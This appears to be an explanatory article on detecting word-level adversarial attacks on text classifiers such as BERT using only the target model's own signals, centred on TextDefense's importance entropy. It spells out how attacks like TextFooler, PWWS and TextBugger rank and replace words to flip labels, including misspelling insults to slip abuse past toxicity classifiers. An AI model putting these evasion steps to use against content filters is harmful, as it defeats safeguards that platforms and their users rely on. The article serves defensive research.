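# Detecting adversarial text with the target model alone

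## Adversarial text and the kinds of detector

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Modern classifiers are neural networks that give each label a confidence between 0 and 1 and choose the label with the highest. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, while its meaning to a human stays the same. Researchers first encountered the problem in image recognition, where small changes to pixel values are enough to cause an error. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so an attacker has to alter letters or replace words, and a careless replacement changes the meaning.

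People who run classifiers can defend them by training them on adversarial examples, or by detecting altered texts and setting them aside. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to prefer detection in some uses. A company that classifies reviews to learn what its customers think gains nothing from a correct label on an attacker's text.

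A detector can look for signs that a text is unusual in the text itself, using a spell checker or a second neural network, or in the behaviour of the attacked classifier, called the target model or victim model. A target-model-only detector computes its score only from the target model's confidence, gradients, uncertainty or hidden states (the lists of numbers that its inner layers compute). It adds at most a threshold or some simple statistics.

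### One attack, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, state two conditions for a successful attack on a text $x$. The target model $F$ must give the altered text $x_{adv}$ a different label, $F(x_{adv}) \neq F(x)$, and the similarity of the two texts must stay above a chosen minimum. Anyone can check the label by running the model. Similarity of meaning is harder to check, so attack programs approximate it by comparing vectors that a sentence encoder, a type of network, produces from the two texts.

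Take an invented review: "The plot was dull and the acting poor." The target model labels it negative with confidence 0.95. The attacker deletes one word at a time and runs the model on what is left. Without "poor" the confidence in "negative" is 0.60, without "dull" 0.70, without "plot" 0.94. The fall in confidence is the word importance score,

$$s_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x \text{ without word } i),$$

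where $F_y$ is the confidence in label $y$. So "poor" scores 0.35, "dull" 0.25 and "plot" 0.01. Each run of the model on one input is a query, and this ranking has cost nine: one for the whole sentence and one for each of its eight words.

The attacker now tries substitutes for "poor". "Inferior" lowers the model's confidence in "negative" to 0.78, and "mediocre" lowers it to 0.66. Neither flips the label, so the attacker keeps "mediocre" and moves on to "dull". Replacing "dull" with "flat" lowers the confidence in "negative" to 0.44 and raises "positive" to 0.56, which flips the label and ends the attack. Any human would still read "The plot was flat and the acting mediocre" as a bad review. A misspelling such as "dul1" might also have worked.

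The search ends as soon as the model's label flips, so the altered text usually lies just across the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. Many detectors depend on the text being this close to the boundary. An attacker who keeps searching after the flip can produce a far-boundary example, which the model misclassifies with high confidence.

Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. Jin and colleagues tested this on short film reviews with BERT, a widely used language model from Google, fine-tuned as a classifier. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when they used the ranking to choose which words to change, but only to 68.3% when they chose the same number of words at random.

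### The attacks that detectors face

Six attack programs recur in tests of detectors. All of them follow this loop but differ in how they rank words and what they insert. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells the important words, for instance "heart" as "herat". A word-based classifier has a finite dictionary, so it treats the misspelt word as a generic "unknown" entry and loses its meaning. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack of the same name that picks whichever of five changes lowers the classifier's confidence most: an inserted space, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, a lookalike character ("fo0lish") or a neighbouring word ("silly" for "foolish"). In tests on commercial services, the attack fooled Amazon's sentiment service on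 every film review.

TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, takes up to 50 close synonyms for each important word, discards those with another part of speech or too little sentence similarity, and keeps the best of the rest. On film reviews averaging 215 words, it cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words, using an average of 1,134 queries per review. PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), draws synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and orders the replacements by a combination of how much the original word matters and how far the substitute moves the model's confidence. In one example, changing only "funny" to "laughable" moved the model's classification of a review from 96.72% positive to 74.78% negative.

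Two later attacks use BERT to generate the new words, so the words fit the surrounding sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out a word, or opens a gap beside it, and uses BERT to fill the blank. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them, then takes BERT's predictions with the original word still in place. On the same set of film reviews, it needed 454 queries on average, well under half as many as TextFooler.

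None of these programs guarantees that the text keeps its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan had three annotators judge the sentiment of original and altered texts from three datasets. The annotators were right on 90 to 96% of the originals but only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's versions. Any benchmark built with such attacks therefore includes texts that humans too would label differently, and a detector that lets one through is scored as missing an attack for what may be a correct classification. Yoo and colleagues also tested a variant of TextFooler with a stricter similarity requirement, but on one set of short reviews it succeeded on only about 80 of some 1,700 texts, too few for an experiment.

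All six attacks work on letters or words. Sentence-level attacks rephrase or insert whole sentences, and tests of detectors for classifiers seldom include them.

### What the attacker and the defender can see

An attacker with black-box access can only send texts to the target model and read the labels and confidences it returns, like any user of a commercial classification service. White-box access adds the model's weights, gradients and hidden states. TextBugger has a version for each kind of access. The white-box version finds important words from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, while the black-box version estimates this sensitivity by deleting words and checking how the output changes.

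The same distinction applies to the defender. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, point out that a firm which rents its classifier through an interface cannot inspect the model's hidden states. The firm can still delete words and measure how the confidence changes, but it then pays for a query per word. A detector that uses only the target model may therefore still be unavailable to some of the people who want it.

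### Measuring a detector

A detector scores each text and flags those above a threshold. Suppose five clean texts score 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.30, and four adversarial ones score 0.06, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. A threshold of 0.15 catches three of the four adversarial texts, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.35 removes the false positive but lowers the true positive rate to 50%.

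The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random adversarial text scores higher than a random clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one adversarial and one clean text. The adversarial text at 0.06 scores higher than two clean texts, the one at 0.20 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. That makes 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5. A detector can have a high AUC but a poor true positive rate at the low false positive rates that a busy service needs, so the two figures should be reported together.

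Many papers add the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial. Yoo and colleagues report all three measures, with the false positive rate fixed at 10%. Their paper defines the true positive rate as precision, but the numbers fit the usual definition. On film reviews that TextFooler altered to fool BERT, their detector has a true positive rate of 96.6% and an F1 of 93.5%, which is what the standard formulas give for equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts.

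Test sets normally contain only successful attacks, made from texts the target model had classified correctly. The attack success rate, the share of attempted texts that the model ends up misclassifying, describes the attack rather than the detector.

### Sorting detectors by what they need

Surveys usually divide detectors by their training data. *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021) and *MEAD* (2022), both on images, call a detector supervised if it learns from adversarial examples and unsupervised if it learns only from clean data. An unsupervised detector can still contain a second network, and *MEAD* lists denoisers and auxiliary models among the unsupervised methods. For detection with the target model alone, it is more useful to divide detectors by what they need besides that model.

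Some detectors need only a threshold. *TextDefense* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes word importance scores much as an attacker would, combines them into one number called the importance entropy, and flags a text when that number is high. Other detectors fit statistics to clean text. The robust density estimation of Yoo and colleagues records where the hidden states of ordinary training texts lie for each label and flags a text whose hidden states fall in a sparse region. Fitting this detector takes about 25 seconds.

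Other detectors are small classifiers trained on signals from the target model. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca and Rando-Ramirez (2022) remove words one by one, record how the target model's logits (its raw scores before conversion to confidences) change, and train a classifier to tell adversarial texts from clean ones by these changes. Although the signals come entirely from the target model, the classifier needs examples of attacks to learn from.

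The remaining detectors also use another language model or a restorer, which is a network or procedure that tries to turn the altered text back into the original. DISP trains one network to find altered words and then recovers the likely originals. FGWS, from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), replaces rare words with common synonyms. RTD-Guard uses a pretrained network to identify replaced words, masks the most suspicious ones and measures how much the target model's confidence changes.

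| Detector | What it adds to the target model | Use of adversarial examples | Target-model-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDefense, by Shen and colleagues | A threshold | A few, to set the threshold | Yes |
| Robust density estimation, by Yoo and colleagues | Statistics of hidden states on clean text | None | Yes |
| Logit reactions, by Mosca and Rando-Ramirez | A small classifier | To train the classifier | No |
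| DISP | Networks that find and restore altered words | To train the networks | No |
| FGWS | Word frequencies and a synonym dictionary | To tune the frequency cut-off | No |
| RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues | A pretrained network that spots replaced words | None in training | No |

A detector is target-model-only in the strict sense if it adds nothing to the target model except a threshold or clean-text statistics. This is separate from being attack-agnostic, which means that nobody designed the detector for a particular attack method or trained it on one. RTD-Guard never trains on an attack but depends on a second network. The detector of Mosca and Rando-Ramirez learns from attacks, although it reads only the target model's outputs. Whether a detector needs an auxiliary network affects its cost and complexity, while calling it attack-agnostic is a claim about how it will handle attacks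 that nobody has seen yet.

Even a detector's threshold can depend on knowledge of attacks. Shen and colleagues set theirs to maximise F1 on a handful of local texts, some of them adversarial. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), a paper on images, counts a method as attack-specific if it learns a threshold to separate clean from adversarial samples. That seems too strict, since a single number can hardly encode the characteristics of one attack. But a threshold tuned on TextFooler's output may be wrong for a subtler attack. Setting the threshold by limiting false alarms on clean text would avoid this problem.

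### Where the term "attack-agnostic" comes from

Detecting attacks from the target model's own signals was an idea that came to text from work on images. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) combined two signals, uncertainty and density. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network 50 times with random units switched off (dropout) and measured how much the outputs varied. To measure density, they compared an image's last hidden state with those of training images that carry the predicted label. Together, the two signals reached AUCs between 0.855 and 0.926 on three image datasets, and each compensated for weaknesses in the other. For example, density still worked on images that the attack had pushed well past the decision boundary, where uncertainty often failed.

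Feinman and colleagues described the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm". This is true of the two signals, each of which can work with a threshold alone, but not of the combined detector that produced those AUCs. That detector is a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), and they trained it on adversarial images from the same four attack families they tested. *MEAD* therefore classifies both signals as supervised detection.

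*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) presents an image detector that checks whether the target model's activations stay consistent under random projections and needs only a little calibration data. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) defines an attack-agnostic method as one that requires no adversarial samples made in advance. Its own detector is attack-agnostic but does not rely on the target model alone, because it trains separate networks to reconstruct that model's explanations of clean images.

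Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, gave the fullest argument for the approach. A detector that learns from known attacks tends to do badly on unknown ones, and defenders rarely know which attack they will face, so they treated the problem as anomaly detection and fitted their detector to clean images only. Over eight attacks, it reached AUCs of 0.949, 0.897 and 0.946 on three datasets, and on most of the attacks it came close to detectors trained on adversarial data. Only one of its two signals, the curvature of the target model's loss, depends on the model, since the other is computed from the raw pixels alone.

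In text, *TREATED* (2021) offered a universal defence that uses a set of additional reference models and makes no assumptions about the attack. Results from Jin and colleagues suggest why comparing models can help. On film reviews, other classifiers still correctly labelled 75 to 90% of the texts that had fooled their intended target. The figure was only 49 to 68% on pairs of short sentences, where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other.

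In March 2022, Yoo and colleagues called robust density estimation "attack-agnostic and model-agnostic", and they tested it on a character-level attack as well as word substitutions. TextDefense, which Shen and colleagues presented in February 2023, was therefore not the first "attack type agnostic" defence in natural language processing, although they described it as the first to their knowledge. They stressed that it trains no auxiliary model, but robust density estimation does not use a second network either and, unlike TextDefense, needs no adversarial examples. TextDefense added a detector that needs only the target model's confidences, whereas density estimation needs its hidden states.

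Newer work has further weakened the link between the two properties. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) trains auxiliary networks on clean images alone, and the 2026 image detector based on CLIP, a general model that links pictures to text, needs no knowledge of the attack or the classifier. RTD-Guard, the closest counterpart for text, uses no adversarial training data, but its design relies on the attacker replacing words. Zhu and colleagues tested it on four word-level attacks.

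## Word deletion and importance entropy

TextDefense detects adversarial text by repeating the first step of most attacks. It deletes the words of every incoming text one at a time and measures how much the target model's confidence changes. Confidence hardly changes for an ordinary review, but it tends to change sharply when almost any word is deleted from a review that an attacker has altered.

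The measure predates the detector. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (2017) used it to decide which words an attack should change first, and offered a gradient as a faster substitute for long texts. Yoo and colleagues report that TextFooler and BAE both rank words by deletion. Shen and colleagues added the observation that the whole set of scores looks different after a successful attack.

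### How an attack changes the word scores

Shen and colleagues plotted the importance scores of words in individual Amazon reviews and found two patterns in clean text. In some reviews, such as a short one praising a television, every score was close to zero, with none much above 0.005. These reviews contain several words that point to the same label, so when one is deleted, the others still support it. In other reviews, a few words scored up to about 0.15 and the rest scored almost nothing. The high-scoring words were ones that matter for the task, such as "poor" in sentiment analysis.

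One review originally began "No mess, no waste: Great product. Very easy to use", and its scores were all below roughly 0.006. The attack changed the first "No" to "Nope", put a lookalike letter into "Great", and turned "easy to use" into "uncomplicated to usage". Afterwards the scores ranged from about −0.25 to 0.5, and many words unrelated to sentiment had large scores.

Their explanation is that an attack removes the words that gave the strongest evidence for the true label. A misspelt word is unknown to the model, and a rare synonym may be one that the model never learned well. The label then depends on the remaining words, including ones that ought to be irrelevant. *Con-Detect*, which describes another detector for text classifiers, similarly reports that the summed contributions of the words are generally larger in adversarial texts than in clean ones.

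Part of the effect, however, comes from how the classifier computes confidence. A classifier with two labels turns the difference $z$ between its two raw scores into a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose deleting a word lowers $z$ by 1. If the confidence was 0.99, it falls to 0.973, and the word scores 0.017. If the confidence was 0.56, as in a text just across the decision boundary, it falls to 0.32, and the same word scores 0.24. An adversarial text near the boundary therefore has large word scores even if the attack has shifted no influence onto irrelevant words, and so does a clean text that the model is unsure about.

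Shen and colleagues accept that adversarial texts are easier to detect when they are close to the decision boundary, and their detector weakens when an attacker pushes texts further across it. They don't compare TextDefense with a detector that flags every text with low confidence. That comparison would help show how much the deletions add to the confidence itself. The simpler detector would need one query per text, while TextDefense needs one for each word and one for the full text.

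### From word scores to one number

The detector first runs the target model on a text of $n$ words and records the predicted label $y$ and the model's confidence in it. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the word importance score $s_i$, which is the resulting drop in confidence in $y$.

A positive score means that the word supported the label. A negative score means that the model became more confident without it, so the word was evidence for some other label. The importance entropy combines the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs:

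$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i| \log |s_i|.$$

If $H$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the text.

An attacker ranks words by their effect on the true label, but the defender has to use the model's predicted label as $y$, and in an adversarial text that label is wrong. Zhu and colleagues argue that this mismatch "severely degrades" detection by word importance. It is a serious problem for a detector that has to locate the altered words, since the words that best support the wrong label need not be the ones that the attacker changed. TextDefense doesn't locate them, and with two labels the mismatch doesn't affect $H$. The two confidences add up to 1, so a deletion that lowers one by 0.2 raises the other by 0.2. Switching labels therefore reverses the sign of every score but not its size, and $H$ depends only on the sizes. With three or more labels, the choice of label can change $H$.

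$H$ applies the formula for Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, to the word scores. Shannon entropy is defined for probabilities that add up to 1, and Shen and colleagues don't rescale the scores to meet that condition, so $H$ isn't an entropy in the usual sense. Rescaling would make their detector fail. Take a clean ten-word text in which every score is only 0.001. Rescaling would raise each score to 0.1, and ten equal scores give the highest entropy that ten words can have. Without rescaling, the scores and $H$ both stay tiny. $H$ therefore depends on how large the scores are as well as how evenly they are spread.

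In March 2025 NESA, the authors' laboratory at Zhejiang University, announced that *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* had accepted the paper under a new title, which replaces "Word Importance Entropy" with a better term, "Word Importance Score Dispersion".

The 2023 version also prints the formula as a total over all words, but its numbers fit an average. Its histogram of values runs from 0 to 0.25, with clean texts close to 0. Under the printed formula, a single word that scores 0.15 contributes 0.28 (using natural logarithms), which is more than any value in the histogram, yet the plotted clean reviews include such words. A total would also grow with the length of the text, but the same narrow range of thresholds works for reviews that average 88 words in one dataset and 228 in another. Finally, Shen and colleagues remark that a random sample of the words gives nearly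 the same value as all of them, as expected of an average but not of a total. Their program most likely divides the total by the number of words.

### A ten-word example

In an invented ten-word review, one word scores 0.15 and the other nine score 0.001 each before an attack. After the attack, the scores are 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Each word contributes its score multiplied by the negative of its natural logarithm to the entropy.

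| Size of score | Contribution of one such word | Such words in the clean text | Such words in the altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.361 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.322 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.285 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.078 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 9 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.35 for the clean text and 1.93 for the altered one. Dividing by ten gives 0.035 and 0.193, so a threshold of 0.05 separates the two.

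The logarithm makes the entropy higher when influence is spread over more words. One word with a score of 0.1 contributes 0.23, whereas ten words with scores of 0.01, which have the same total, contribute 0.46 together. This suits the pattern the detector looks for, in which many words matter a little more than they should.

The formula gives too little weight to words with very high scores. A word's contribution peaks at a score of about 0.37 and then declines, reaching zero at a score of 1. If deleting one word takes the confidence from 0.99 to 0.01, the word scores 0.98 but contributes only 0.02, as much as a word that scores 0.0035. Few words in a long review change the confidence that much, but a single insult could do so in a short comment whose label depends on it.

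### Which part of the scores carries the signal

For each dataset, Shen and colleagues drew 500 texts at random, attacked them, and tested the detector on the altered texts and their originals. With BERT as the target model, the detector's AUC on Amazon reviews was 0.968 against TextBugger, 0.975 against TextFooler and 0.959 against PWWS. PWWS doesn't rank words by deletion alone, so the detector doesn't depend on the attacker using the same measure as the detector.

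In a test of five more attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.848 on BERT-ATTACK to 0.987. BERT-ATTACK also produced the most natural text. A program trained to judge grammar accepted 82% of its output, compared with 30% of the misspelled text from DeepWordBug, on which the AUC was 0.963. This fits the explanation based on unfamiliar words, since replacements generated by BERT are likely to be familiar to a BERT classifier.

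Shen and colleagues tested whether the entropy formula matters by replacing it with eight ordinary statistics of the same word scores. The averages over the three main attacks were as follows.

| Statistic of the word scores | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Importance entropy | 0.975 |
| Quartile deviation (third quartile minus first) | 0.972 |
| Standard deviation | 0.933 |
| Range | 0.915 |
| Third quartile | 0.901 |
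| Mean | 0.702 |
| Midrange (midway between highest and lowest) | 0.655 |
| Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.369 |
| First quartile | 0.222 |

The quartile deviation, the width of the middle half of the scores, does practically as well as the entropy. The gap of 0.0036 is smaller than the discrepancies between the paper's own tables, where the entropy's AUC on TextFooler is 0.975 in one and 0.983 in another. Most measures of spread work, so there is little reason to think that information theory explains the result.

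The mean does badly, probably because these eight statistics keep the signs of the scores. In an altered text, some words support the wrong label while others still point to the true one and have negative scores, so the two groups partly cancel in the mean. The first quartile, the value below which the lowest quarter of the scores lie, fits this explanation. Its AUC is 0.22, which means that the altered text has the lower first quartile in 78% of pairs. Shen and colleagues conclude from this poor AUC that the lower scores look alike in clean and adversarial texts, but the AUC would then be near 0.5. An attack therefore stretches the scores in both directions, which explains why a measure of spread captures so much of its effect.

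It is less clear how many words are involved. Mosca and colleagues had already built a detector in 2022 that used the changes in a model's output when words are removed. They trained its classifier on each text's changes, sorted by size, then examined it with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. In most cases, only the few largest changes carried an important signal. This fits poorly with the claim that an attack spreads influence across a text.

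Unusual importance scores must be common throughout an adversarial text, because two randomly chosen words are enough to detect it almost as well as the full text does. To save queries, Shen and colleagues computed the importance entropy from a random sample of words. On Amazon reviews, which average 88 words, two words gave an AUC of 0.944, ten gave 0.965 and the full text gave 0.975. If only five words in such a review reacted unusually to deletion, a random pair would include at least one of them about 11% of the time, and the AUC could hardly rise above 0.56.

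The two findings are still compatible. If the largest reactions already separate most texts, a trained classifier does not need the smaller ones, and SHAP will rate them as unimportant even though they contain much the same information. The two detectors also use different outputs: Mosca and colleagues use the raw scores, and TextDefense uses confidences. Close to the decision boundary, converting scores to confidences enlarges every reaction, including those for words that barely affect the raw scores.

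### Gradients in place of deletion

A gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, however long the text is, so it would be a cheaper way to score words for a defender with white-box access. Shen and colleagues expected it to work poorly. BERT and similar models split uncommon words into several pieces, and the gradient at one piece may not represent the word. They tested this by taking as a word's score the size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that word's vector,

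$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i} \right\rVert_1,$$

and leaving the rest of the method as it was. The AUC fell to between 0.12 and 0.18 on Amazon reviews and between 0.22 and 0.26 on Yelp reviews.

They took this as evidence that gradients don't capture the importance of words. But an AUC of 0.12 is far below chance, so the score is informative. If the detector flagged texts with low values instead of high ones, the AUCs would be 0.74 to 0.88, which is worse than deletion but well above chance.

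The entropy formula may have caused the reversal. It was designed for scores between 0 and 1, and a gradient summed over the hundreds of numbers in a word's vector can easily exceed 1. Above 0.37, a larger score contributes less to the entropy, and above 1 its contribution is negative. If altered texts have larger gradients, as texts near the decision boundary generally should, the formula would rank them below clean ones. Shen and colleagues offer other guesses, including that the loss surface is too smooth or that altered texts lie near one of its extremes, where gradients are small. A plot of the raw gradients would show which explanation is right.

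Later work also suggests that gradients are worth reconsidering. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) compared several ways to find the words that an attack had changed, and ranking by gradient did significantly better than ranking by attention, a hybrid method or random choice. For word-level attacks, the better a method identified the altered words, the better their detector performed, with a correlation of 0.65. The detector masks each important word and measures how much the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, shifts. A trained network then classifies the text using both the importance scores and these shifts.

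### Choosing the threshold

Shen and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest F1 score for each of seven attacks, and it was always between 0.04 and 0.06. Using 50, 100, 200 or 500 adversarial examples made no real difference either. In a larger test with 1,000 examples from TextBugger and TextFooler, they settled on a range of about 0.04 to 0.07.

This agreement means a defender could set the threshold to 0.05 without generating any attacks, which would remove the detector's only use of adversarial examples. Performance still varies within the range. On texts from TextBugger, raising the threshold from 0.04 to 0.07 lowers the true positive rate from 98% to 84% and the false positive rate from 17% to 9%. The trade-off looks like this for two other attacks.

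| Threshold | TextFooler: true positives | TextFooler: false positives | BAE: true positives | BAE: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 36% | 100% | 48% |
| 0.03 | 99% | 19% | 98% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 12% | 97% | 19% |
| 0.07 | 91% | 8% | 86% | 13% |
| 0.09 | 79% | 4% | 73% | 9% |

BAE has more false positives than TextFooler at every threshold, even though false positives come from clean texts, which the attack should not affect. The reason is probably that each test uses the originals of the altered texts as its clean examples. BAE succeeded on only 41% of texts, presumably those the model was least sure about, and such texts have larger word scores even before they are altered. Across the seven attacks, lower success rates go with higher false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate was 9% for an attack that succeeded on 97% of texts and 19%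 for BAE, with the others in between.

The false positive rate from such a test therefore depends partly on the attack. Ordinary traffic would include texts that no attack could flip, which should cause fewer false alarms. It would also include texts that the model misclassifies without any attack. The tests leave out these texts, which often lie near the decision boundary.

Maximising F1 on equal numbers of clean and altered texts also favours catching attacks over avoiding false alarms. At the threshold with the highest F1 for each of the seven attacks, the detector flagged 9 to 19% of the clean texts. A defender who wanted to flag at most 5% of clean texts would need a threshold near 0.09 for TextFooler and would miss about a fifth of the texts it altered.

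### How the target model affects detection

A detector that relies on the target model can only be as good as that model's reactions. Shen and colleagues examined this by training BERT on different amounts of data, from 500 to 500,000 reviews. They trained seven models on Amazon reviews and seven on Yelp reviews, stopped each when its loss on held-out data was lowest, and attacked them all. The results for the smallest and largest Yelp models were:

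| Training reviews | Accuracy on clean text | Average attack success rate | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91.2% | 83.3% | 0.938 |
| 500,000 | 97.6% | 94.7% | 0.973 |

More training data made the model more accurate and attacks on it easier to detect, but it also made the model easier to attack. On Amazon reviews, the average attack success rate rose from 84.3% to 94.9%.

A defender cares about the share of attempts that both flip the label and escape detection. If the small Yelp model's detector caught 90% of successful attacks, 8.3% of all attempts would succeed undetected. The large model's detector would have to catch 91.2% of successful attacks to match that. The improvement in AUC is probably large enough, but Shen and colleagues don't report true positive rates for these models.

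They suggest that more data gives the model a more complex decision boundary, so more texts lie close to it. This would make it easier for an attacker to push a text across the boundary and for the detector to notice the attack. To test this, they trained a model on Yelp reviews for four passes through the data (epochs) and saved it at 20 points during training. The AUC and the accuracy on held-out text both climbed steeply during the first epoch and then fluctuated. The loss on held-out text began to rise after the first epoch, a sign of overfitting, but the AUC did not fall.

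Neither experiment measures the shape of the boundary, so the idea remains a conjecture. A simpler explanation would also fit. A better-trained model is more confident about clean text, so its word scores on clean text shrink, while an attack that stops as soon as the predicted label flips still leaves the altered text near the boundary. The gap between clean and altered text would then widen even if the boundary's complexity did not change.

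A comparison of architectures weakens the evidence that when a model is easier to attack, it is also easier to protect. Besides BERT, Shen and colleagues used three of its variants (RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ALBERT) and BART, which has a different structure and can also generate text. On Amazon reviews, the average AUC was about 0.97 for BERT and between 0.976 and 0.984 for the other four. DeBERTa had the highest AUC, yet of those four it had the lowest attack success rate, averaging 87% compared with 91 to 93% for the others.

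TextDefense also generally worked on the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word after another. But the detector's average AUC was only 0.814 on the long film reviews of the IMDb dataset, where the LSTM had low accuracy even on clean reviews. TextDefense therefore can't be expected to work as well with a mediocre classifier as it does with a well-trained BERT.

Detection also depends on the set of labels. It worked well on AG News, which sorts articles into world news, sport, business and science, and less well on a set of Twitter messages labelled with six emotions. Shen and colleagues point out that two of the emotions, love and joy, are close in meaning. A model's predictions will often be uncertain between the two even for a non-adversarial message, and uncertain predictions produce the large word scores that the detector treats as a sign of attack.

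### Failures on toxic comments

TextDefense did worst on two abuse-detection datasets, one of Twitter messages and one, Jigsaw, of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. With a higher threshold of 0.07, it caught 83% of the altered Jigsaw comments on average and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones. On Twitter messages altered by PWWS, it caught only 68%. By comparison, it caught 90 to 95% of altered reviews while wrongly flagging 10 to 15% of clean ones.

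Shen and colleagues read the missed texts and found that many of the edits had changed the true label. PWWS had replaced "stupid" with "stunned" and "suck" with "draw", which removed the insults. It had also added abuse by replacing "mean" with "bastardly" and "can" with "crapper". PWWS takes its synonyms from a dictionary that groups words by sense, but it doesn't check which sense fits the sentence. A comment without its insult is no longer toxic, so the model correctly classifies it as harmless. Its word scores look normal, so the detector doesn't flag it, and the test counts this as a miss.

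The same thing happens in film reviews. The replacements in missed texts included "awful" to "awesome" and "funny" to "laughable". The PWWS paper had presented the second as an example of a successful attack.

Shen and colleagues therefore maintain that their detector still works against real adversarial examples. Their argument has some merit, but it explains only part of the failure. They don't say how many of the missed texts had changed meaning, and no independent readers judged them. They also examined only the missed texts. If PWWS often reverses the meaning of a comment, some of the texts the detector caught must also have changed meaning, and a fair count would exclude those too. Changed labels also can't explain the false alarms, because nobody had altered the clean comments.

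Some of the altered comments are plainly still abusive. In one example presented as typical, TextBugger's misspellings produced a comment that includes the words "GO TO THELL", and the model's output went from 98% toxic to 98% harmless. In another, two misspelt words in a string of insults changed the output from 97% toxic to 98% harmless.

These confidences suggest that a second cause is how many words carry the evidence. In a product review, the evidence is usually spread over many words, so an attacker who changes them one by one approaches the boundary gradually and stops just beyond it. In an abusive comment, the evidence may be only one or two words. When the attacker disables the last of them, the confidence jumps from one extreme to the other, even though the attacker stops at the first flip. The remaining words are ordinary, and deleting any of them changes little.

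Short texts may also be more prone to false alarms. The Twitter messages average 16 words, so if the importance entropy is an average, one decisive word can add up to 0.023 to it, a third of the threshold. In a film review of 228 words, the same word would add less than 0.002. A clean message with three or four strong words could therefore approach or cross the threshold. Length can't fully explain the false alarms, since the Jigsaw comments also produced many and average 71 words, not many fewer than the Amazon reviews. For misspelt insults, Shen and colleagues recommend running a spelling checker alongside the detector.

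## Reactions to deleting, masking and replacing words

TextDefense deletes words and summarises the resulting changes in the model's confidence as one number. Other detectors mask words or swap them for synonyms, and some record the model's raw scores, predicted label or hidden states instead of its confidence. All these detectors assume that small changes to a text affect the model's response more when the text is adversarial than when it is ordinary.

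### Margins after removing one word

Mosca and Rando-Ramirez call their measure Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). Their detector notes the label $y^*$ that the target model predicts for the full text, then replaces one word at a time with a token that stands for an unknown word. Each time, it computes the margin between the logit of $y^*$ and the highest logit of any other label:

$$\mathrm{WDR}(x_i) = f_{y^*}(x \setminus x_i) - \max_{y \neq y^*} f_y(x \setminus x_i),$$

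where $x \setminus x_i$ is the text without word $i$. If the margin is positive, the model keeps its label without the word. If it is negative, the label switches.

One example is a review that calls a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which flipped the label from negative to positive.

| Word removed | Margin in the original review | Margin in the altered review |
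|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" (altered: "tough") | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" (altered: "silly") | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either substitute restores the negative label. Removing "absolutely", which the attack left unchanged, lowers the margin by 3.23 in the altered review but by only 0.03 in the original. This one example supports the claim of Shen and colleagues that an attack shifts influence onto unrelated words. The steep middle of the confidence curve can't explain the difference, because the margin is measured in logits, before that curve is applied. With two labels, a margin of 4.02 corresponds to 98% confidence, so a detector that flagged only low confidence would have missed this text.

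WDR is the margin that remains after a word is removed, whereas TextDefense uses how far the model's confidence falls. Most words in a long text barely affect the prediction, so most WDR scores are close to the full text's margin, and the list of scores also reflects how confident the model was before any word was removed.

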